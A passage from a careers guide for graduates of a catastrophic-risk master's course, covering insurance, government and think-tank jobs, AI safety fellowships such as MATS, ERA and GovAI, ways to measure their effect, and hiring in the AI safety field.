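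Aon, a large insurance broker, hires graduates to do this in London. Its 2026 programme had places in three teams, which worked on natural catastrophes, cyberattacks and testing other people's models. Applicants needed at least an upper second in a quantitative subject and some programming, ideally in Python or R. Aon also said much of the work would appeal to geographers and that it welcomed applications from people with a master's or a PhD.

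Hana's engineering degree would meet the degree requirement, but a classmate with a philosophy degree probably wouldn't meet it, since the MPhil has no compulsory statistics module. The course could still help at interview, because Aon wants people who can explain complicated ideas simply and Hana has practised presenting research to classmates from other subjects. She could also talk about what happens when a flood and a power cut coincide.

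But few recruiters would notice the MPhil early on. Aon's applicants take an online assessment, then record a video interview, and some go on to an assessment centre from mid-January. Hiring managers see CVs only at that last stage. Applications for the 2026 programme closed on 5 December 2025, about two months after the first MPhil students had started, so anyone who wanted to go straight from the course to Aon had to apply before they had any marks.

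Nationality also matters, because Aon hires graduates on permanent contracts and they need their own right to work in the UK for as long as the job lasts. A temporary visa may not be enough, so this could exclude quite a few people in a class from 14 countries.

The pay is decent for a first job, judging from only two adverts. Gravitas Recruitment Group's *Graduate Catastrophe Risk Analyst* (2026) offered £37,000 at a reinsurer in the Lloyd's market, London's centre for specialist insurance. Applicants needed a degree in natural hazards, physical geography or a related subject. Eames Consulting's *Catastrophe Modeller* (2025) offered £40,000 to £45,000 at a specialist insurer. At £37,000, Hana would earn £2,000 a year more than in a £35,000 engineering job. That difference would take many years to repay her fees, and she might have got the same job without the MPhil.

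She would also face strong competition. targetjobs' *Meet Ilya, Graduate Catastrophe Research Analyst at Aon* profiles someone who had a PhD in structural engineering and seismic risk before starting a graduate-level job. According to the Royal Geographical Society, insurers, reinsurers and brokers advertise jobs directly, and specialist recruitment companies also serve the market. Contacts can help too. PreventionWeb's *MSc Risk and Disaster Science* says that insurers and catastrophe-modelling firms often come to UCL's networking events, where students may meet employers.

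### A pandemic that costs $13.6 trillion

Some people in insurance work on much larger disasters. Lloyd's (2024) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a hypothetical pandemic at three levels of severity and estimated the lost economic output over five years. In an earlier scenario, Lloyd's (2024) did the same for a volcanic eruption, with a volcanic winter as the worst case.

| | Pandemic | Volcanic eruption |
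|---|---|---|
| Least severe case | $7.3 trillion (1.1% of world GDP) | $1.3 trillion (0.2%) |
| Most severe case | $41.7 trillion (6.4%) | $4.8 trillion (0.7%) |
| Average, weighted by probability | $13.6 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Expected loss | $396 billion | $14 billion |

The expected loss is the average loss multiplied by the chance of the event. Dividing the expected loss by the average loss gives the chance the modellers assumed, about 2.9% in five years for the pandemic and 0.9% for the eruption. An analyst who thinks a pandemic is twice as likely should double the expected loss to $792 billion.

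The volcanic winter shows where a global-risk graduate could be useful. Lloyd's compares it to the 1815 eruption of Tambora and mentions crop failures, yet the loss is smaller than in the mildest pandemic, possibly because GDP is a poor measure of hunger. Farming is only about 4% of world output, so losing a tenth of it for a year would directly cut that year's GDP by 0.4%, or five-year GDP by less than 0.1%. The knock-on effects would be larger, but a modeller who looked only at the GDP loss could miss a famine. Hana should know to ask how many people would go without food.

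Even the worst pandemic in the table leaves nearly 94% of expected output intact. Insurers have little commercial reason to model much worse events, since human extinction would leave no one to make a claim. Most of their work concerns regular losses. *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (Howard, 2026) takes that figure from the modelling firm Verisk, which had raised its estimate by $19 billion in a year. A new analyst will probably spend far more time on hurricanes than on engineered viruses.

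The insurance industry shows signs of interest in wider dangers. Willard (2026), in *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity*, describes an analysis by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics of how AI and supply chains can spread losses in new ways. ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, investments that lose money when a specified disaster happens and let insurers share large risks with investors. Regulators hire people with similar skills. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority ran a stress test of insurers in 2026. In *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026), Lloyd's welcomed the results in November as evidence of its market's resilience, though it has an obvious interest in that reading.

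### Keeping the payments running

Jobs in operational resilience need less mathematics. Banks, insurers and technology companies employ people to keep essential services running when something fails. In Britain, financial regulators require many firms to identify their important services and set the longest interruption customers could tolerate.

A bank might decide that customers can go 24 hours without making payments. Its main data centre has fuel for 48 hours, but the telephone network that staff use to approve large payments has batteries for only six, so the service would fail 18 hours too early. The analyst's job is to find that dependency and persuade somebody to pay for a backup.

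This work is close to Hana's dissertation on hospitals without electricity, and she could take the dissertation to an interview. A politics graduate could also learn it, because much of it consists of interviewing people about what they depend on, running exercises and writing reports. Charlesworth at IBM and Kaur at Arm both took risk degrees and now do related jobs. But the MPhil teaches little about financial regulation or computer systems. A candidate who has never worked in a large organisation may also find it hard to tell a senior manager that a plan won't work.

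### Government

The usual graduate route into the British civil service is the Fast Stream, a development programme that moves people through several posts and prepares them for senior jobs. Applicants take online tests and then go to an assessment centre. Tens of thousands of people usually apply for about a thousand places. Starting pay has been around £30,000 in recent years, several thousand pounds less than the reinsurer offered. Applications normally close in the autumn for jobs that start the following September, so MPhil students have the same timing problem as at Aon.

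Departments also advertise individual jobs all year round, and someone with a few years' experience may do better applying for those. A master's may raise an applicant's starting grade, as the King's graduate thought theirs had. 80,000 Hours thinks government jobs are sometimes fairly influential relative to how hard they are to get. That judgement covers the sector as a whole, but the Fast Stream is one of the harder ways in.

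National risk assessment is the most obvious place for a global-risk graduate. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates the work. Specialists across government describe a reasonable worst case for each danger, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, and estimate its likelihood and the harm it would do. The Cabinet Office publishes an unclassified version, the National Risk Register. The 2023 edition put the chance of a pandemic in the next five years at between 5% and 25%. The Lloyd's scenario implied a figure of 2.9%, and Hana could reasonably spend her first week working out how far the two describe the same event.

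Her training should help her notice when two dangers on the list could combine, as they did for the grain importer. But the job also involves getting ten departments to agree on a paragraph, and Durham's vocational dissertation might be better practice for that.

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology department, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Many of its jobs are for machine-learning researchers and engineers, and in 2025 it advertised technical posts at £65,000 and above, far more than a new official normally earns. The MPhil's six-hour elective on AI does not prepare students for these posts. A graduate could more realistically apply for policy or programme work there, ideally with a dissertation on how governments should respond when a model fails a safety test.

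Nationality and security rules narrow the choice further. The civil service reserves some sensitive posts for UK nationals. Most others are also open to Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and some European citizens who already have the right to live there. An American or Chinese student with a work visa would usually be ineligible.

Even eligible applicants may have to wait months for clearance. Vetting officers usually need to check about five years of a person's history in Britain for Security Check clearance and about ten for Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to top-secret material. Hana's classmates who arrived the previous October could be refused solely because they hadn't lived in Britain long enough. Students on Commonwealth Shared Scholarships normally have to return home afterwards, so a ministry or disaster agency there is a more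 relevant employer.

American students can also apply for a fellowship from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington. The institute trains people who understand AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, and supports them for up to two years while they work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. Most permanent jobs in federal agencies are open only to US citizens. The fellowship gives congressional offices expertise they rarely have the money to hire, such as a biosecurity specialist.

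The number of fellows Horizon places is a weak measure of its success, because an office gives up little by accepting an expert when someone else pays the salary. If 20 fellows find hosts and 15 are still in policy jobs three years later, on ordinary salaries, employers have shown that they value them. If only three are, the programme has mostly supplied temporary staff. Even if 15 stayed, judging the programme's effect would require comparing them with similar people who went to Washington without help.

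In 2023 Politico reported concerns that this arrangement could let a donor worried about extreme risks from AI shape legislation by paying for staff in the offices that write it. Horizon replied that it wasn't pursuing particular policy goals. Fellows need the trust of their host office, which probably requires at least openness about who pays them. Cremer and Kemp's worry about a small group's moral views guiding policy applies here as much as in a university.

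### Think tanks

Think tanks research policy and try to get officials to use the results. Most are small, so they tend to hire for a specific project. Candidates usually have to submit writing and complete a short task, such as drafting a briefing in a few hours. Junior research jobs in Britain often pay about as much as the Fast Stream but are less secure. The MPhil prepares people better for research than for writing briefings.

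Jess Whittlestone's career shows one route into a think tank. She studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford and took a doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick. She then worked on AI ethics and policy at Cambridge for several years, at CSER and a neighbouring centre. In 2022 she began leading AI policy work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the government on extreme risks.

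By then she had a doctorate, publications and years of contact with officials, so a new MPhil graduate can't expect the same job. 80,000 Hours says it can make sense to start as a researcher and move into policy later, but that it isn't always easy to succeed at both.

The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, has tried to attract people from existential-risk studies. Its *What will the project do?* argues that the nuclear policy field has been shrinking and that much of its thinking still dates from the twentieth century. The network wants newcomers who can connect nuclear weapons with climate change, biological threats and AI. It also wants people who work on those risks to understand nuclear issues.

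This describes the Cambridge electives almost exactly, and a student who wrote a dissertation on nuclear war and food supplies would have something to offer. But a think tank can want new talent without having the money to hire. If the field is shrinking because donors have left, a newcomer may find plenty of events and very few jobs. Before choosing a dissertation topic to suit such an employer, a student should ask how many junior staff it has hired in the past two years and how long their contracts were.

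### Whether leaving research is a loss

CSER designed the MPhil partly to produce informed partners in policy and industry, so a graduate who joins a ministry is serving one of the course's aims. Researchers alone could describe the problem facing a country that imports its grain, but they would have no say over how much grain it stores. Somebody in the agriculture ministry has to propose a reserve, find the money for it and defend the spending in years when nothing goes wrong.

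Insurers can reduce risk as well. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of losing £5 million because its generators run out of fuel, and a larger fuel tank would halve that chance. The tank would save the insurer an average of £50,000 a year. If the insurer passes this on as a lower premium and the tank costs £30,000 a year, the hospital has good reason to buy one. An analyst who understands blackouts might get the discount into the contract.

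Investors have influence too. Physics Today mentions a CSER researcher's bond-index project, meant to help large investors see where their money goes and avoid, for example, fossil fuels or AI. A graduate at a pension fund would be well placed to use such an index, though that alone wouldn't prevent a catastrophe.

These examples apply best to disasters that fall well short of extinction. The hospital's insurer has a customer to charge and a loss it can price. Nobody buys insurance against the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and if a dangerous pathogen escaped from a laboratory and killed millions, the laboratory would pay for only a small part of the damage. Government matters more for these dangers because it can set rules for people who would never pay for all the damage their mistakes caused.

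People can also drift into ordinary work. Hana might join a reinsurer meaning to study extreme floods, but spend six years pricing hurricane cover in Florida because that is what clients pay for. The work is useful, but her employer could have hired another engineer to do it. By then she might earn £60,000 and have a mortgage, which would make it hard to accept a two-year think tank project at £35,000.

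80,000 Hours recommends learning a useful skill at any well-run organisation and moving to a more relevant one later. This is sensible advice for people who do move, but it makes drift hard to recognise, because someone who will move in year five can have the same job in year three as someone who never will. Anyone following this plan could set a date in advance to review it, preferably before pay rises make leaving harder.

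People working in finance can also contribute by donating, which 80,000 Hours includes among its options. A graduate earning £37,000 who gave away a tenth would donate £3,700 a year, so ten such graduates could fund one £37,000 salary. Those donations would be useful, but most of these graduates would probably do more for the field by being good at a relevant job.

People who join an institution with good intentions may not keep them either. Amadae of CSER recalled that it was "eye-opening" how easily military leaders in role-playing exercises could be persuaded to buy more types of weapons. The officers were presumably intelligent and well informed already, and a junior official with an MPhil would be under more pressure to agree with everyone else, so including people who understand escalation in these decisions may not be enough.

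The sector a graduate enters is a poor guide to whether the move was a loss to existential-risk work. The civil service, for example, includes both pandemic planning, which is what the degree was for, and parking policy, which mostly isn't. The first class's reported destinations fit CSER's aims reasonably well, but they are also consistent with graduates taking the jobs they would have taken without the degree.

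Telling these apart requires knowing the course's counterfactual effect, the difference between what graduates did and what they would have done without it. Suppose ten of the 30 go into government, and seven of those ten had planned to before they arrived. If all seven would have succeeded without the MPhil, the course is responsible for at most three of the moves. It might still have made those seven better officials, but a list of job titles wouldn't show that.

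Cambridge could get a fair estimate of the degree's effect by following the people on its reserve list who narrowly missed a place. They resemble the students in ability and interests, so they show roughly what would have happened without the degree. After one, three and five years, CSER would ask both groups about their plans before applying, their current job, the share of their working week spent on catastrophic risk, and any decision that went differently because of them. The last answer would be unreliable unless a colleague could confirm it.

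One class is too small to measure the course's effect. If 50% of graduates and 30% of near-misses worked mainly on global risk after five years, the 95% range for the 20-point difference would run from about −4 to 44 points with 30 people in each group, so the course might have had no effect. With five classes, or 150 people in each group, the range would narrow to between 9 and 31 points.

The fifth class will start in October 2029, so its five-year answers wouldn't arrive until 2035. But CSER would have to ask applicants about their plans before it decides whom to admit, because people tend to remember having always wanted the career they ended up with.

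## Fellowships between study and a first job

Someone who finishes a degree without a job offer can apply for a late-stage fellowship, a paid, selective placement that lasts several months and should lead directly to a job. MATS, the largest of the three fellowship providers described here, trains people mainly in technical AI safety. ERA runs a programme in Cambridge on AI safety and governance, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) prepares people for governance and policy work in London and Washington. All three concentrate on AI, so a graduate most interested in volcanoes or nuclear war has to find a related AI question or apply elsewhere.

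Hana could find one. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers have studied how somebody might use AI to attack an electricity grid. Hana has just spent months on what happens to hospitals when the grid fails.

### Getting a place and a mentor

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* sets out three selection rounds for the fellowship that starts in January 2027. Candidates send a written application, and some then take a 20-minute reasoning test. In August, GovAI pays the stronger candidates to do a work test from home. It interviews candidates and contacts their referees in September, then makes its decisions in October. If GovAI keeps this calendar, Hana would have to apply at about the time her MPhil ended in July, and then support herself for six months until the fellowship started.

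GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal, which suits someone with only six hours of classes on AI. Hana might write a report on how long hospitals could run after an AI-assisted attack on the grid, and which backups a regulator should require. She would also go to weekly seminars and show unfinished work to the other fellows.

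At MATS, mentors do most of the choosing. All applicants first submit a general application with a short reasoning test. Those who want to run experiments on AI models then take further assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. MATS invites applicants who pass to apply to "streams", each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. Mentors interview applicants, set them tasks and rank them, while applicants rank the streams.

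A classmate of Hana's with a mathematics degree might prefer mentor A to mentor B. If A has one place and ranks somebody else first, but B ranks her first, she goes to B. If no mentor ranks her, she doesn't get a place, however well she did on the tests.

Unlike MATS, ERA admits people before helping them develop a project and find a mentor. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes short essays, an interview for about the top fifth of candidates, and a second interview for the most promising. Somebody with an unusual question probably has a better chance at ERA, but a MATS fellow knows before arriving who will supervise them.

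MATS (2026) analysed its own selection process across several cohorts and found that a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the people admitted. Everything in the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. Mentors rate only the people who got in, which makes any test look less useful than it is. Even so, some of the people MATS narrowly rejects would probably have done as well as some it accepts.

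### Money, extensions and introductions

| | MATS | ERA | GovAI (London) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2027 dates | 19 January to 10 April | 18 January to 26 March | 18 January to 9 April |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, about $19,200 in total | £10,000 | £12,000 |
| Other support | Housing, meals, travel and computing | Travel, visa support and meals in working hours | Travel to London and weekday lunches |
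| Intake | About 120 per cohort | More than 200 people so far, across all its programmes | 81 in 2025 and about 100 planned for 2026, including Washington |
| What can follow | 6 to 12 more months at $7,680 a month | At least 6 more months, for the top fellows | One-year research posts |

MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. GovAI's Washington fellowship pays $21,000 for three months, more than the London one, but the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States. In London, GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa.

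ERA and GovAI both pay about £1,000 a week in Britain. That is a higher rate than a new catastrophe modeller's £37,000 a year, but it lasts only three months, and GovAI's fellows have to pay their own rent in London. Pay affects who can take part. When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 30% said they would have come without a stipend, so presumably most of the others needed at least some money.

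Many fellows stay on afterwards. MATS says more than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one. The extension gives them time to finish a paper, but they may not start their first ordinary job until more than a year after the fellowship began.

Fellowships also connect people to employers. ERA introduces fellows to organisations in the field, and GovAI encourages its fellows to discuss their next job with its staff and contacts. MATS has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a fellow may spend 12 weeks working for someone whose team is hiring. An employer who learns little from a coding test can ask the mentor what the fellow was like to work with.

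In a 2025 MATS survey of alumni, 32 respondents said the programme had helped them by improving their research or technical skills. That was the most common answer, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

Generalists have had fewer options. In 2026 GovAI tried out an "applied track" for people with experience in areas such as operations, communications, fundraising or research management, because demand for them was growing. These fellows do a practical project instead of traditional research. The track is a small step towards supplying the managers Baum described as scarce.

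### Where the fellows went

GovAI says about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the rest are in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, among which GovAI counts technical AI safety. MATS says 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The higher figure doesn't show that MATS is better at finding people jobs, because GovAI leaves out temporary work and neighbouring fields and counts people one year after they finish, while MATS combines people who finished last year with people who finished in 2022.

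An earlier MATS advert gave a figure of 80% for people who finished before 2025. The newer, lower figure includes the 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find work, so it doesn't necessarily mean that older alumni are leaving.

"Working in AI safety" also doesn't always mean having a job. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. A small group who had stayed on for an extension that year, apparently 18 people, looked even less settled. Within five months, according to MATS, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation and 17% had not found a job.

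ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of more than 200 former fellows and their employers, which include Britain's AI Security Institute and the RAND Corporation. It gives no percentage for the whole group, so it shows that fellows can get good jobs but not how often they do. The list places Claire Dennis at GovAI, although a profile of her on the same page lists her current employer as Microsoft.

The broadest evidence is one analyst's review of 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including these three. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. The analyst extracted the data with AI tools, then judged by eye who worked in the field, without a formal definition, and considers the result a rough indication. The count of people who took more than one fellowship is more reliable.

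| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before or after | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |

The figures of 29.8% for ERA and 32.3% for Talos, a placement-focused fellowship, include people who did the other fellowship first. Only about a fifth of each group went on to another fellowship. All these percentages are probably too low, because some of the 647 were still doing a fellowship, and people may leave a less prestigious one off their profile.

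A second fellowship may be worthwhile. Some people need six months of support to change careers, and students often do several internships before they choose an employer. But a fellow who moves from ERA to GovAI is still at the fellowship stage and takes a place that a newcomer could have had. The profiles don't show why fellows did this. If they mainly needed an income, a small grant to finish their research might have served them better.

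### The alumni nobody found

The 647 include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who are perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. If the profiles cover 40% of alumni and 80% of those people work in the field, they make up 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of all alumni. What the other 60% do is unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 32%, if none of them work in the field, to 92%, if all of them do.

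More generally, if c is the share of alumni in the data and r is the share of those who stayed, the true share lies between

cr and cr + (1 − c).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − c, the share of alumni who are missing. It can therefore be narrowed only by finding more alumni, not by checking the known profiles more carefully. The 2024 MATS survey has the same problem because it reached 46% of alumni, so its 78% is consistent with a share among all alumni of anywhere from 36% to 90%.

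Neither extreme is likely. Someone who has left for an ordinary software job has less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship, which would make 80% too high. But a few senior people may have removed any mention of the fellowship because strangers kept writing to them. If the missing alumni were half as likely as the others to work in the field, the true share would be 32% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%.

A fellowship's staff could pick 60 of the missing people at random and keep writing, phoning and asking their old mentors until they had traced them all. If 30 of the 60 were still in the field, the 95% range would be about 37% to 63% for the missing group and about 54% to 70% for all alumni. A few days of work would have narrowed the range for all alumni from 60 percentage points to about 15. A larger online survey might achieve less, because people could ignore it.

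### What they would have done anyway

Fellowships select people who already want to work in the field and who mentors think are good at it. These people are the most likely to find a job there without help, so a programme can have a high retention rate and still have little effect on their careers.

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 computer scientists who already publish on AI safety. A year later 80 work in the field, but 75 would have done so anyway, so the fellowship's counterfactual effect is five people. A second fellowship admits 100 nurses, diplomats and engineers. Of these, 50 stay in the field and 10 would have entered it without the fellowship, so its counterfactual effect is 40 people despite its lower retention rate.

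Some programmes ask alumni what difference the programme made. One ERA fellow from 2023 thought it "highly likely" that they wouldn't have their current job without the fellowship. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. These answers are useful, particularly when people give a specific reason, such as meeting a co-founder. But "possibly" is a weak word, and people who feel grateful may overestimate how much they needed the help. One alumnus said MATS had probably moved them into technical research but wasn't sure this was a good thing.

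A programme's effect also depends on what its participants would have done without it. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, argues that without such programmes junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with many AI safety organisations and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Some would succeed. In a fair comparison, people outside the programme would therefore be free to do all of this. Kidd also says that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better than one by the programme or its funders.

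### Comparing fellows with near misses

An evaluator could follow the applicants who almost got in, as Cambridge could follow the people on its reserve list. MATS is a better place to try this because its cohorts are larger and more frequent. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. After scoring the applications, MATS passed roughly 600 to mentors, made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list.

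Comparing people just above and just below the cut-off at 600 would show very little about the fellowship, even though their scores were almost the same. Mentors hardly ever chose anyone from the bottom of the 600, so people just above the line were almost as unlikely to become fellows as those just below it.

The waiting list is more useful. An evaluator could compare the 60 fellows whom mentors had ranked lowest with 60 people who stayed on the waiting list. Suppose 80% of the fellows and 65% of the waiting-list group work in the field two years later. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference would be about −1 to 31 points. Three similar cohorts, now one year's intake, would narrow it to about 6 to 24 points, so MATS could have a rough answer years before Cambridge could.

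Rejected applicants often try again, which complicates the comparison. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the 2026 summer applicants, about 26%, had applied before. If the fellowship raises a person's chance of working in the field by 15 percentage points, and a third of the waiting-list group get into a later cohort and benefit as much as the first group did, the difference between the groups shrinks to 10 points. Leaving out the people who got in later would be worse, because they may be the most determined of the waiting-list group. The evaluator should keep everyone in their original group and divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in participation, which gives 10 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 15 points.

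Competition for jobs is harder to correct for. Suppose 60 fellows and 60 applicants who narrowly missed a place compete for the same 60 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 30. With it, employers prefer the fellows, who get 40 jobs and leave 20 for the others. An evaluator would find a difference of 33 percentage points in the share hired, even though the field employs as many people as before. Employers may have better-trained staff, but an evaluator would need evidence about their work to measure that benefit.

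A lottery would give cleaner evidence than any of this. When a mentor can't choose between two applicants for the last place, MATS could toss a coin and track both applicants' careers. Mentors might object to leaving the choice to chance, but their information about who will do well is already poor, so they would probably lose little.

### Whether a job at a frontier company counts

MATS counts jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its successes. Many fellows want to work for these frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Most people in the small 2024 extension group were aiming for such a job, though none clearly got one at the time.

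On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter asking employees who put safety first to leave AI companies. He argues that their safety work does not slow a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He admits that he spent years believing whatever allowed him to continue the work he loved. He also rejects the argument that a responsible company must build powerful AI before a less responsible one does.

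Bengio would like people to work for organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He therefore has an interest in recruiting them, though he presumably founded LawZero for the reasons he gives in the letter. He also accepts that insiders have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public.

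Defenders of these jobs give that last point much more weight. Some safety work tries to make a model less harmful without making it worse at following instructions or writing code. Nobody can test that properly without access to the company's models and the many demands they have to meet. Defenders also think it is useful to have some people inside the company who understand the dangers and can see what is happening.

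The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that some important colleagues who stayed agreed publicly that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. A person can hold that view and stay if they think their work reduces the danger more than it speeds the company up.

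The two sides disagree partly about what happens after somebody leaves. If Hana's classmate turns down a safety job at a company, the company will probably hire the next person on its list. If that person is nearly as good, the company loses little and she can do all her work for somebody else. If that person cares much less about safety, her refusal may do harm. Bengio is asking many people to leave at once, which would have a different effect because a company can't easily replace a whole team. It might slow down or release the next model with fewer checks.

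Some alumni also do work that has little to do with safety. The LinkedIn analyst estimated that about 30 of the 647 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Among MATS alumni, people in safety jobs outnumber those who make models more capable by about eight to one. At that ratio, each job making models more capable would have to do about eight times as much harm as a safety job does good to cancel out the benefit.

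That calculation wouldn't persuade Bengio, because it assumes that safety jobs at these companies do good. If those jobs mainly make it easier to sell more powerful models, many of the eight count as harm rather than good. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the safety teams, and much less about the few alumni who went to work on capabilities.

Some jobs fall between the two positions. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026), Joe Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. His years inside Anthropic will probably help him there. A fellow who starts at a company may later make the same move, but a high salary can make leaving harder, as it could for Hana in reinsurance.

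Fellowships can publish their results without settling the argument first. MATS could report separately how many alumni work on safety at frontier companies, do other work there, or have jobs in government, nonprofits and universities. If 75 of 100 alumni worked in the field and 25 of those were on company safety teams, a reader who agreed with Bengio would count 50 successes and one who agreed with the defenders of these jobs would count 75.

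## Why trained applicants and vacant posts coexist

One AI safety organisation recently received 670 applications for a special-projects job. Other employers in the field get hundreds of applications for a post, leave it open for months and still say they can't find enough people. Someone with a good degree and a fellowship who has been rejected many times may find that claim hard to believe.

Trained applicants and vacant posts can coexist because most applicants aren't the kind of people employers are short of. Nearly all the published evidence comes from AI safety, so it is only a rough guide to hiring in biosecurity, nuclear policy or a centre like CSER. The broadest summary is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), which reviews about three years of posts and documents on hiring, collected in late April. Żurek had been in the field for only four months and asked more experienced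 people to comment on the review. Much of the material comes from MATS and a few grantmakers, which could bias it in ways that are hard to predict.

### Openings and fellows

A field has openings when it grows and when people leave:

openings per year = N × (g + l)

N is the number of people at the start of the year, g is the growth rate and l is the share who leave. A field of 1,000 people that grows by 20% and loses 10% has 300 openings, 200 for new posts and 100 for replacements.

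In 2025, about 115 AI safety organisations had the equivalent of roughly 600 people working full-time on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, according to one count. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. Nobody seems to have measured how many leave, but if that growth continued and 10% left each year, the technical side would have 600 × (0.21 + 0.10) = 186 openings a year. Żurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, which would be about twelve for each opening.

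The staff count is probably too low. It misses many academics who work on safety outside any safety organisation, and a member of one university centre said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the count. Some people in the field speak of a few thousand researchers. The table shows how much an undercount matters, using 2,250 as the number of fellows. The larger field, the faster growth and the leaving rate are assumptions.

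| | Technical staff | Growth | Leaving | Openings a year | Fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted staff, past growth | 600 | 21% | 10% | 186 | 12 |
| Counted staff, faster growth | 600 | 50% | 10% | 360 | 6 |
| Larger field, past growth | 3,000 | 21% | 10% | 930 | 2.4 |
| Larger field, faster growth | 3,000 | 50% | 10% | 1,800 | 1.3 |

Fellows outnumber openings in every row, but many fellows aren't new job-seekers. Some take several fellowships. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists Jazon Szabo, who already had a doctorate from King's College London and had completed two other technical fellowships, one at MATS. Anyone who takes two in the same year counts twice in the total. Others have a degree or a job to go back to. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, expects to accept well over 500 people in the latest round of SPAR, a part-time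 research programme that people can combine with a degree or a job.

Suppose a fifth of the 2,250 places go to people who have already had one that year. That leaves 1,800 people, and if half of them are students or already have work, 900 are looking for a job. That is about five per opening if the field has 600 technical staff, but about one per opening if it has 3,000. The totals alone therefore can't show that the field trains too many people.

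Acceptance rates are just as easy to misread. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. Pivotal, another research fellowship, usually accepts about 3%. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a fellowship in Cape Town that accepted about one applicant in 100.

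But the same people apply to many programmes. If 1,000 people all apply to the same ten programmes, each with 30 places, every programme accepts 3% of its applicants, yet up to 300 people get a place. Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. A low acceptance rate can therefore mean that a programme has few places, that it sets a high standard, or that its applicants apply to many programmes.

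### Too few people to supervise beginners

Most openings are not for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6% were clearly open to someone early in their career, meaning that the title included a word like "intern" or "junior", or the advert set a minimum of two years' experience or less. Another 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Most of the other titles did not indicate seniority. Only 11 adverts set a minimum level of experience, and the median of those minimums was four years.

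A one-day count exaggerates this gap because hard-to-fill posts stay listed longer. Suppose employers advertise 60 senior and 60 junior jobs over a year, and take six months to fill each senior job and one month to fill each junior one. On an average day, 30 senior jobs and five junior jobs are open, so junior jobs make up only 14% of that day's listings, even though they are half of the jobs advertised over the year. However, many senior jobs are never advertised publicly, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

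Employers say they hire few beginners because they have nobody to supervise them. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits and government bodies. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote up his impressions, mostly without counting how many people made each point. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and fewer of the interviews covered governance.

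The interviewees said a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so extra money doesn't automatically create junior jobs. Employers become extremely selective and look for people who can work almost alone from the start. Some large organisations, however, had people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.

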